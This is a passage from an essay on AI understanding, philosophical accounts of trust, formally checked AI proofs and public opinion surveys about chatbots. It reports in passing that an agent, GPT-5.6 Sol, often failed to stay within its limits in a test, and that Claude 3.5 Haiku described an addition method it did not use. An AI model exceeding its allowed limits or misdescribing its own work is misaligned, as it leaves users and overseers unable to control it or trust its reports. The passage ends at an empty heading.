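### Adding one way and explaining another

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by several methods at once. One part of the network estimates that the sum is about 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third deals with the last two digits. Together they produce 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

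The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by whatever means reduced its errors. People also misdescribe how they do things, but a bookkeeper who claims to have carried the 1 usually did. The mismatch between explanation and method matters less when the explanation is about something the reader can check. The bookkeeper can test a chatbot's claim that a SUMIF formula adds up only the rows marked "paid", but she can't test its claim that it considered every relevant tax rule before answering.

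Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of methods is typical. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some parts recite memorised text, some use crude shortcuts, and some apply a general method. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

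Even if a model has a sound method, another part of the model may override it. Researchers found a circuit that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the premises are about. But models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits, because other circuits responded to how plausible the statements were. Something similar might explain why models in the ARC experiments stated a rule correctly and then broke it, although those experiments didn't look inside the models.

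People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts, whereas language models have no comparable drive towards simplicity. The clock network did end up with a simple method, but only because its training penalised large weights. The bookkeeper can't tell from a correct formula which of the model's mechanisms produced it.

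### Goldstein and Levinstein's case for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, meaning states that can be true or false of it. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so they take five conditions from different theories and argue that models meet them all:

| Condition on the internal states | Evidence they cite |
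|---|---|
| They carry information about the world | Probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2 |
| They cause the system's behaviour | Changing Othello-GPT's board changes its moves |
| They support recognisable reasoning | The clock network replaced memorised sums with a general method |
| Their structure mirrors that of the world | After seeing codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blues |
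| They result from a process of selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce error |

The case is strong for some internal states of some networks but weaker for any one chatbot, because the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems, and the experiment with colours used only GPT-3's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They suggest that in cases like the incoherent street maps, the representations exist but are very complicated and depend heavily on context.

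Goldstein and Levinstein answer three sceptical challenges. One is that a model trained on text has no senses. They reply that text connects the model to the world indirectly, and that a capable reader can form hypotheses about whatever produced a text. In support, they cite an experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Many current models also process images. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein say it is unclear whether Bender and Koller's octopus could represent the coconut catapult.

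On one reading, the "stochastic parrots" challenge is that models can't represent the world because developers train them only to predict words. One reply is that representing the world can help a model predict words, just as being able to add can. This reply works against that version of the challenge, but the original "stochastic parrots" passage was mainly about whether anyone means anything by the text a model produces. Finding a map of an Othello board inside a model doesn't settle that question.

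The clock network succeeded on sums it had not seen in training, and Othello-GPT succeeded on the quarter of games left out of its training. These results refute the remaining objection, that such networks can only memorise, but they don't show how much a large model relies on memory for a particular answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which they think also require stable dispositions to act. Software agents that write code can plan, test and revise their work over many steps, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users set the goals, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open.

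### What a critic can accept

Someone who thinks that only living things understand can accept every experimental result in this section. They can agree that Othello-GPT contains a map of the board and uses it, but object that an illegal move does the model no harm. Searle could call the clock network's trigonometry more syntax. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness can agree that a single feature responds to many descriptions of a bridge, but deny that the model experiences anything when the feature is active. None of Goldstein and Levinstein's five conditions requires experience, and Millière and Buckner point out that even a system with some form of agency need not be conscious.

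These critics do have to give up the claim that a network trained on sequences of symbols can never form an internal model of what the symbols describe. They also can't blame the failures on a lack of life or consciousness. Neither street model was alive, yet the one trained on random routes handled most detours and the one trained on shortest routes did not. The main difference between them was the routes they had learned from.

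## Whether trust requires a trustee that understands

The bookkeeper's friend might accept that the chatbot is good at formulas and still tell her that she can't trust it. In the everyday sense, she can trust a chatbot the way she trusts a ladder. But many philosophers use "trust" more narrowly, and on their accounts the friend could be right even if the chatbot never made a mistake.

### Betrayal and disappointment

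Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, the philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), he might have disappointed them but wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will. A friend who lies to you, however, betrays you, because you depended on her good will and gave her the chance to harm you. Katherine Hawley draws a similar contrast in an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes. If a shelf gives way under a vase, it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by the shelf.

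People can also keep relying on something they no longer trust. Baier imagines customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in their local shop. If they have nowhere else to buy food, they keep relying on the shop, but with suspicion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else. The proposal that it is reliance on someone's good will has some well-known problems. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Hawley instead proposes that trusting someone means believing she has made a commitment and relying on her to keep it.

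Applied to AI, these accounts support a short argument:

1. Trusting something means relying on its good will or its commitments.
2. A language model has neither.
3. So people can rely on a language model but can't trust it.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against a European Commission expert group that wanted to cultivate "trustworthy AI". According to Ryan, AI has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, so it doesn't meet the conditions for trust set by the main accounts.

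The argument doesn't mention understanding, but premise 2 is easier to defend if models lack it. To have good will towards the bookkeeper, a trustee must understand that she exists and needs something, and to make a commitment it must understand what it is committing to. So on these accounts, trust requires a trustee that understands. Understanding isn't enough, though, since a good swindler understands his victim. These accounts also don't exclude every possible machine. Karen Jones, who defended a version of the good-will account in 1996, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

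Baier adds that trusting people usually means giving them some discretion. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kindly he meant it, because he didn't realise where his job ended. Trust probably depends most on understanding in cases like this. The bookkeeper gives a chatbot little discretion when she asks for a formula, but she would give an agent a lot if she let it reorganise the company's files. Still, she needs an agent to stay within its limits, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's test and GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't, and whether Astra understood those limits is a separate question.

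### Trusting a rope

Some philosophers reject premise 1. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on her is low. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, still distinguishes trust from reliance, but in his sense people trust something when they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will hold. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests the ground before each step, so she relies on it without trusting it, whereas she trusts firm ground because she walks on it without wondering whether it will hold.

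Nguyen accepts Baier's view that a feeling of betrayal is a sign of trust, but argues that people also feel betrayed by objects. Climbers react to a bad rope with something much sharper than disappointment, and earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground. He thinks this is because we make such things part of our own activity, so their failure is like finding that our memory or our hands have failed us. He thinks Baier's and Hawley's accounts describe another form of trust, and he doesn't want to replace them. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also allows trust in objects, as part of a basic stance that people must take before they can form any justified beliefs.

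Sanford Goldberg has suggested that when a phone fails, its owner's resentment is really directed at the manufacturer. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's intentions.

If Nguyen is right, the bookkeeper can trust a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. That doesn't make her trust wise, because an unquestioning attitude would lead her to paste in a formula without checking the total.

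Ryan and Nguyen could agree on how often a chatbot is wrong and still disagree about whether anyone can trust it. Someone who only wants to rely on an answer faces the narrower question of what she would gain if its source understood the subject. The three main proposals are that understanding predicts success in new cases, that it lets a speaker give reasons and correct errors, and that it makes the speaker answerable. How much each matters depends on whether anyone can check the answer itself.

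### A proof and a painkiller

In a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. For example, a transformation that doubles widths and triples heights keeps points on the horizontal axis on that axis. The invariant subspace problem asks a similar question about Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. If an operator stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, must it map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself?

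On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude built an operator as the limit of simpler ones, which extend operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Claude then derived a contradiction from assuming that this operator had an invariant subspace of the required kind.

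Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a program accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files, and three separate checking programs accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Readers can therefore accept the result without having an opinion about Claude's mind. Even a system that produced 99 bad proofs for every good one would mislead nobody if the checkers rejected the bad ones.

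Expert understanding had been a less reliable guide. In 2013, the specialists Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo, who helped answer the question for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, also announced the opposite answer for Hilbert spaces in 2023. Go Check Yourself points out that his result and Claude's can't both be true.

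People still have to understand what the theorem states. A checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that no machine compared the statement in Lean with the one in Anthropic's paper. Go Check Yourself therefore unpacked the definitions and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just the wider class. It also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, a change that makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered version.

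Such a comparison can show that a proof establishes less than was claimed. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some computing problems take to solve, covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Sometimes a program can make the comparison. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a program confirmed that the statement of the theorem Claude had proved in Lean matched the one already in the standard library of formal mathematics.

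Now suppose the bookkeeper has a sore back and asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The answer depends on which tablets she takes and how well her kidneys work, because some combinations can damage the kidneys. No program will reject a bad answer. She may not discover the mistake later either, since her back may improve either way and kidney damage often causes no symptoms at first.

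### Success in new cases

According to Queloz and Beckmann, people ask whether someone understands because they can't watch her deal with every situation. A track record could make the question unnecessary if it were long enough and covered the right situations. The bookkeeper's experience is too short and too narrow. Most of the chatbot's last thirty answers were about spreadsheets, and even if all thirty were correct, its error rate could be one in ten, because a system with that rate would get thirty in a row right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

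Kant's neighbours had a much longer record to go on. But according to a well-known story, he missed his walk because he was absorbed in Rousseau's *Émile*, and nothing in the record could have warned them. Knowing why he went out and what might keep him at home would have helped, but that understanding would have been theirs, not Kant's. Similarly, a climber judges an old rope by what she knows about how ropes wear out, and the rope doesn't need to understand anything.

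Researchers could test a chatbot on thousands of medical questions and publish its error rate for each type. The bookkeeper would learn more from these rates than from an opinion about whether the chatbot understands medicine, provided the test questions resembled hers. A doctor writing a test question is likely to include the facts that matter, whereas a patient may leave out her tablets because she doesn't realise they are relevant. The bookkeeper would also need results for the model she is using, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra shows.

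No set of tests covers everything, so evidence that a model uses a sound method would still be useful. Researchers found such evidence in the small network that learned clock arithmetic. On the representational account, this is evidence of understanding. Learning that the chatbot was alive or conscious, however, wouldn't help the bookkeeper predict its next answer unless she also knew how that affected its accuracy.

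### Reasons and corrections

A good doctor can explain why ibuprofen might be risky, and will change her advice if the patient mentions something new. Her reasons are most useful to a listener who can check them. A Lean proof is the extreme case, because it spells out every step for a program to check. A patient can check very few of a doctor's reasons and mostly takes the explanation as a sign of skill. A chatbot's explanation is a weaker sign of skill. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, gave a clear but wrong explanation of how it had added two numbers.

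Correcting errors also depends on outsiders more than one might expect. Gallardo and Cowen acted as people hope experts will when they withdrew their paper and promised to announce nothing further until other specialists had reviewed the work. The promise was an admission that an expert's own understanding isn't a sufficient safeguard.

The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that when a language model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. Three models that were each wrong in 10% of cases would all be wrong together in one case in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but in one case in ten if they always made the same mistakes.

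The bookkeeper can ask a second chatbot about ibuprofen, but she will probably leave out the same facts, and she can't read the answer critically the way a pharmacist can. A pharmacist would probably begin by asking which tablets she takes.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would call this judgement, which he contrasts in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel. Someone who exercises judgement is committed to getting the world right, not only to handling a description of it correctly. Smith builds on Haugeland's work and agrees that this commitment requires caring about what happens. He recommends giving reckoning tasks to reckoning systems, but worries that people impressed by these systems will also use them where judgement is necessary.

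That is sensible advice about the ibuprofen question, since a good answer to the question as typed could be a bad answer for her. But it is hard to tell in advance which tasks require judgement. Checking a proof is clearly reckoning, but finding a promising construction used to look like judgement. While working on its proof, Claude read a construction OpenAI had used for a more modest problem. OpenAI's version keeps the operator's blocks separate, while Claude's version links copies of the same block by small disturbances. Developers can also train a chatbot to ask about tablets. Smith could say that this would still only be reckoning, but the patient would be just as safe if the chatbot asked whenever it should.

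### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater give another reason for caution. They use Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that shows indifference to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit at least in a mild sense that requires no intention to deceive, because its designers built it to write convincing text and it has no concern for whether the text is true. They also dislike the word "hallucination" for its errors, since it suggests that normally accurate perception has gone wrong, while they think the same process produces both true and false answers.

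Chatbots probably don't care about truth. But people avoid relying on bullshitters partly because a person who stops caring about the truth usually stops tracking it, and a machine can track the truth without caring about it. A thermometer doesn't care whether a child has a fever, but it is more accurate than a worried parent's hand. When developers train a model with a verifier, they make its answers depend on what is correct, whether or not the model cares about the truth.

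The criticism is stronger when training relies on people's ratings. Raters can't always tell whether an answer is correct, so training may favour answers that only seem correct. This problem is more likely to affect advice about ibuprofen than a spreadsheet formula, unless the raters are doctors or pharmacists with time to check. It doesn't affect Claude's proof, because Lean would have rejected an invalid proof, however convincing.

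### Someone to answer for the advice

A doctor who gives bad advice may have to explain herself, pay compensation or stop practising. This gives her a reason to be careful and the patient some remedy if she isn't. But someone other than the source of the advice can be held responsible for it. After Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline in effect told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

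So a responsible person or company can provide much of what an answerable machine would. How much depends on whether the person can recognise a bad answer. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's reply and knows which tablets the bookkeeper takes can stop her from following bad advice. A doctor who approves hundreds of replies a day without time to read them doesn't improve them, so the patient gains little beyond the ability to sue the doctor.

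The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the more closely we monitor and constrain someone, the less we trust her. That can be a loss between friends, but the bookkeeper seems to lose only time by having a pharmacist check a chatbot's advice.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Checking a proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that companies use famous problems as benchmarks, when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, sometimes for years,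 until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a large number of hurried AI solutions will disrupt this process.

They want to protect human understanding. They would have the same reason to complain about a model that understood the invariant subspace problem perfectly but taught people nothing.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, which differ by 6 each time. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers in this way always ends in n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1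 to n. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the topic much better than he would have if a teacher had simply told him.

He didn't sign because he thinks mathematicians have different aims. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell them their attitude was wrong.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two further criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that some human proofs are too long for anyone to take in fully. He would add formally verified machine proofs to the same toolkit. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the signatories that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities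 and journals have rewarded results for decades, so mathematicians should also examine the incentives they created themselves.

Timothy Nguyen's point is a good defence of relying on Claude's theorem. But the signatories could accept it, since they don't argue that checked proofs are unreliable. Within days of the theorem's release, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the construction for human readers. Someone who only needs the theorem for another proof can skip his explanation and rely on the checkers.

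## What the public believes about AI competence

"Trust in AI" in a survey can mean several things besides confidence in AI's competence. If a pollster asks the bookkeeper whether she trusts AI, she could say yes because the chatbot's formulas have worked, which is a judgment about competence. But she could also say yes because she is happy to go on using it, or no because she is suspicious of the company that runs it or thinks her nephew will lose his job to AI.

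*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, that touched on all four.

| Subject | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of chatbots | People who don't use them | 45% give distrust of the information as a major reason, 30% as a minor one |
| Use of chatbots | All adults | 49% ever use one, 24% do so daily |
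| Confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 8% have a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% little or none |
| Effect on society over the next 20 years | All adults | 16% expect it to be positive, 40% negative, 31% equally both |

At least 8% of adults use chatbots despite having little or no confidence in the companies, since 49% use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, so at least 14% do both. People aged 65 and over are less likely to use chatbots (23%) and also less likely to expect harm (35%).

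Use had risen from 33% in 2024. The earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once. The new one asked whether they "ever use" one, which is narrower, so the change in wording probably didn't cause the rise. Surveys by different organisations are harder to compare. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults said in May that they had used a large language model in the past week. In the February survey, only about 34% used a chatbot several times a week or more. People may disagree about what counts as use. In February, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% of adults read them but say they don't use chatbots.

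Poll results on the pace of AI are steadier. In February, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% said it was developing too fast.

In the February survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots help how informed they are, and 10% said chatbots hurt it. No question covered whether users thought the answers were accurate. This one came closest, but people can feel well informed by answers that are wrong.

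### Why people stay away, and what they think AI is

Non-users rated five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, doubts about accuracy for 45%, not knowing how for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%. Since non-users make up 51% of adults, about 23% of all adults don't use chatbots and count doubts about accuracy as a major reason. Those who lack interest may still think chatbots are excellent. Because the pollsters supplied the list, nobody could answer that chatbots don't understand language.

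The survey also asked people to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) sorts the replies into categories. Chatbots were the most common at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (including *The Terminator*) at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned agents. When a pollster asks whether "AI" is reliable, some people are judging ChatGPT while others are judging robots from films. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify which system a question is about applies to opinion polls too.

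### Fear as a sign of confidence

People can be pessimistic about AI's effects and still think it is capable. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. It found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, and 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Both answers make most sense if respondents think AI is, or will become, good at difficult work, although a worker who thinks AI is useless might still fear that her employer will replace her with it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports a similar combination from a survey of over 7,300 adults in October. They expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs, and their overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100.

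Expectations also depend on the subject. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 44% of the US public expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but only 23% expect a positive effect on jobs. AI experts are much more hopeful, at 84% and 73%. The same person may be hopeful about AI in medical care and worried about its effect on jobs, and a single figure for "trust in AI" would hide that difference.

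*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed more about what it would be able to do in future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

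Anthropic's staff aren't neutral judges, because they have a financial interest in AI's success and many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. They also seem to save more time with AI. Among staff, 59% said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. So people can agree that a chatbot writes good formulas but disagree about how much time it saves them.

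The public's answers also implied large effects on economic growth. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among staff. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual rate. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to agree about what capable AI would do to jobs but disagree about how capable it will be.

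### Whether people think chatbots have minds

Some people attribute conscious experience to chatbots, as well as competence. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which participants read a short description of consciousness and then estimated the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences. Roughly two-thirds answered above zero, and Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to attribute some experience to language models. That is a generous reading, because it treats a person who answers 1% the same as one who answers 90%. A careful philosopher who thinks chatbots are almost certainly not conscious might also answer above zero.

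In the newer Global Dialogues survey, from 2025, roughly a third of more than 3,000 people in about 70 countries said they had at some point "believed their AI chatbot to be sentient or conscious". This question is more direct than the earlier one, but it covers passing impressions as well as settled beliefs. The two results can't show a trend, because the earlier one concerns probabilities rather than whether people have ever held the belief.

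People were most impressed by behaviour that seemed to adapt to them, such as a gradual change of tone or a question they hadn't prompted, and less by simple expressions of sympathy. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than average, while southern Europeans were more open to the idea. The survey averaged only about 43 respondents per country, too few to draw conclusions about individual countries.

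Shevlin distinguishes attributions that people would stand by on reflection from playful ones, like a reader's concern for a character in a novel. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine was plainly sincere when he said publicly in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was conscious. He looked for a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. Many people who chat with an AI companion are probably somewhere in between, or don't know how serious they are.

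Neither question was about understanding or accuracy. Experiments can test whether attributing a mind to a chatbot makes people more likely to take its advice.

### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Before running the studies, they polled 301 people, and 64% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

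In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were on average about 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer, or half a point lower for ten.

In a study of 1,000 adults, those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were slightly more receptive to AI products, even though they rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. The data therefore don't support the explanation that people who know little about AI are more receptive because they overestimate it. The study is unusually direct evidence that willingness to use AI and belief in its competence are different things.

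Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical, and that this awe makes AI attractive to them. Their example is a program that predicts how funny a joke is. Someone who thinks this takes a sense of humour will be amazed that a machine can do it, while someone who knows that a program can find patterns in people's ratings of jokes will be less impressed. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this statistically accounted for part of the link between lower scores and attraction to AI.

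If the explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need anything distinctively human. In the last study, some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others considered tasks such as checking sources for a news outlet. People with lower scores were more willing to give AI tasks like the editorial, but the pattern reversed for tasks like checking sources. The bookkeeper's formula belongs with the checking tasks, so this evidence suggests that knowing more about AI would make her more willing to ask for one.

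The researchers measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything, so the studies can't show that a course on AI would make people less receptive to it. The effects were also small. In the study of 1,000 adults, people who answered ten more of the 17 questions correctly scored, on average, only about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale of receptivity.

The comparison between countries is the weakest part. It uses responses to four statements in an Ipsos survey from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One was "I trust companies using artificial intelligence as much as I trust other companies", which someone who trusts no company could agree with. Another was that AI products would profoundly change the respondent's daily life, which someone who dreaded the change could also agree with. Countries with more agreement on one statement tended to have more agreement on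 the others. This might reflect a general attitude to AI, or only that people in some countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement.

The February survey of US adults does not necessarily contradict Tully and colleagues. It found that 60% of people with higher incomes had heard a lot about AI, compared with 44% of people with lower incomes, and that 66% used chatbots, compared with 41%. But people who have heard a lot about AI may not do well on a test about it, and using a chatbot is one way of hearing about AI. Income also affects what jobs people do, and therefore how useful a chatbot is to them.

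### What people say and what they do

Nearly all these figures are self-reported, so they are reasonable evidence of people's opinions but weak evidence of their behaviour. In the February survey, 34% of adults said they interact with AI less than several times a week, but someone who doesn't realise that her email program uses AI to filter spam can't count it.

Surveys are even less informative about what people do with a chatbot's answers. Gottfried and colleagues report that 42% of chatbot users sometimes ask for medical advice, but the figure doesn't distinguish a patient who reads the advice and calls a pharmacist from one who stops taking her tablets. Rainie and Anderson report that 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on language models for answers. That worry may lead some of them to check answers more often than other users do.

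A questionnaire also can't show whether someone's trust is well calibrated unless the researchers know which of the answers they accepted were right. The bookkeeper might sincerely tell a pollster that she doesn't trust chatbots, then paste in the next formula from one without checking the total.

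## How claims about AI change belief and trust

The bookkeeper's answers to a pollster about chatbots depend partly on what other people have told her. Her friend says the chatbot doesn't understand a word, while the company that sells it may call it an expert. Either remark could change what she believes about the chatbot, how much she trusts it, or whether she checks its next formula. A remark may change one of these without changing the others.

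### What the public hears

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* reports. He also said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

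These are claims about ability, although "felt like talking to" describes an impression, and a model that makes a good impression can still be wrong. Listeners may also hear a claim about understanding, because people with doctorates have had to defend their work to experts. "Expert in anything" is hard to test, since nobody has a doctorate in every subject. OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra was more specific. It gave separate scores for mathematics and office work, so readers could at least see that the model was better at one than the other.

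The makers of Replika, an artificial companion, advertise it as "the AI companion who cares". Taken literally, this is a claim about consciousness, because caring about someone normally involves feeling something.

Critics often say that models only predict the next word. Strictly, this describes how a model produces text and leaves open what it can do, understand or feel. Critics usually mean it as an argument that models don't understand, as they do when they call models parrots, but a listener may take it to mean that models will give bad answers.

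Product warnings are about ability. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI also stressed that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical professionals, as DIGIT reports. Both messages could be true, since a doctor can examine a patient and take responsibility for her treatment. But neither would help the bookkeeper judge a particular answer about ibuprofen. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help much either, because it doesn't include how often it makes them or about what.

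Finally, a model's output can contain claims about the model itself. Taken literally, "I understand" is a claim about understanding, and "I'm sorry to hear that" is one about feeling. A model trained on human writing would probably produce such phrases whether or not they were true of it, so they are weak evidence, but they may still affect readers.

### Machines, tools or companions

To find out whether such messages change people's minds, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each less than five minutes long. They based them on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a complex system by its physical workings, by what it is for, or by treating it as an agent with intentions. The videos had the same narrator and similar introductions and endings, but differed in the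 middle:

- The machine video explained how a model predicts one word after another.
- The tool video described uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests.
- The companion video called models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. The 470 people whose answers they analysed then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers sorted the 40 capacities into three groups based on how the ratings correlated. The group they called "emotional" also includes having free will and holding beliefs.

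| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for physiological capacities. To check whether people were just repeating what the companion video had told them, Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities it had mentioned, and the effect remained. Still, people who had just heard that a model truly cares about them gave emotional capacities an average rating of only 2.15, so most of them evidently didn't believe it.

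The machine and tool videos didn't detectably change which mental capacities people attributed to models, but both made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video, against 4.70 with no video). People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48). None of the videos affected how confident people were that they could learn to program a model.

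Trust in models' outputs was highest, at 4.77, after the tool video, which was about practical uses. It was lowest, at 4.31, after the companion video, which led people to see the most mind in language models. The other two groups were in between.

Watching a video also made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities (an average of 4.95, versus 4.47 without one), even though the ratings differed depending on which video they had watched. A short explanation can apparently make people more confident without bringing them closer to agreement.

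### Whether the videos changed what people did

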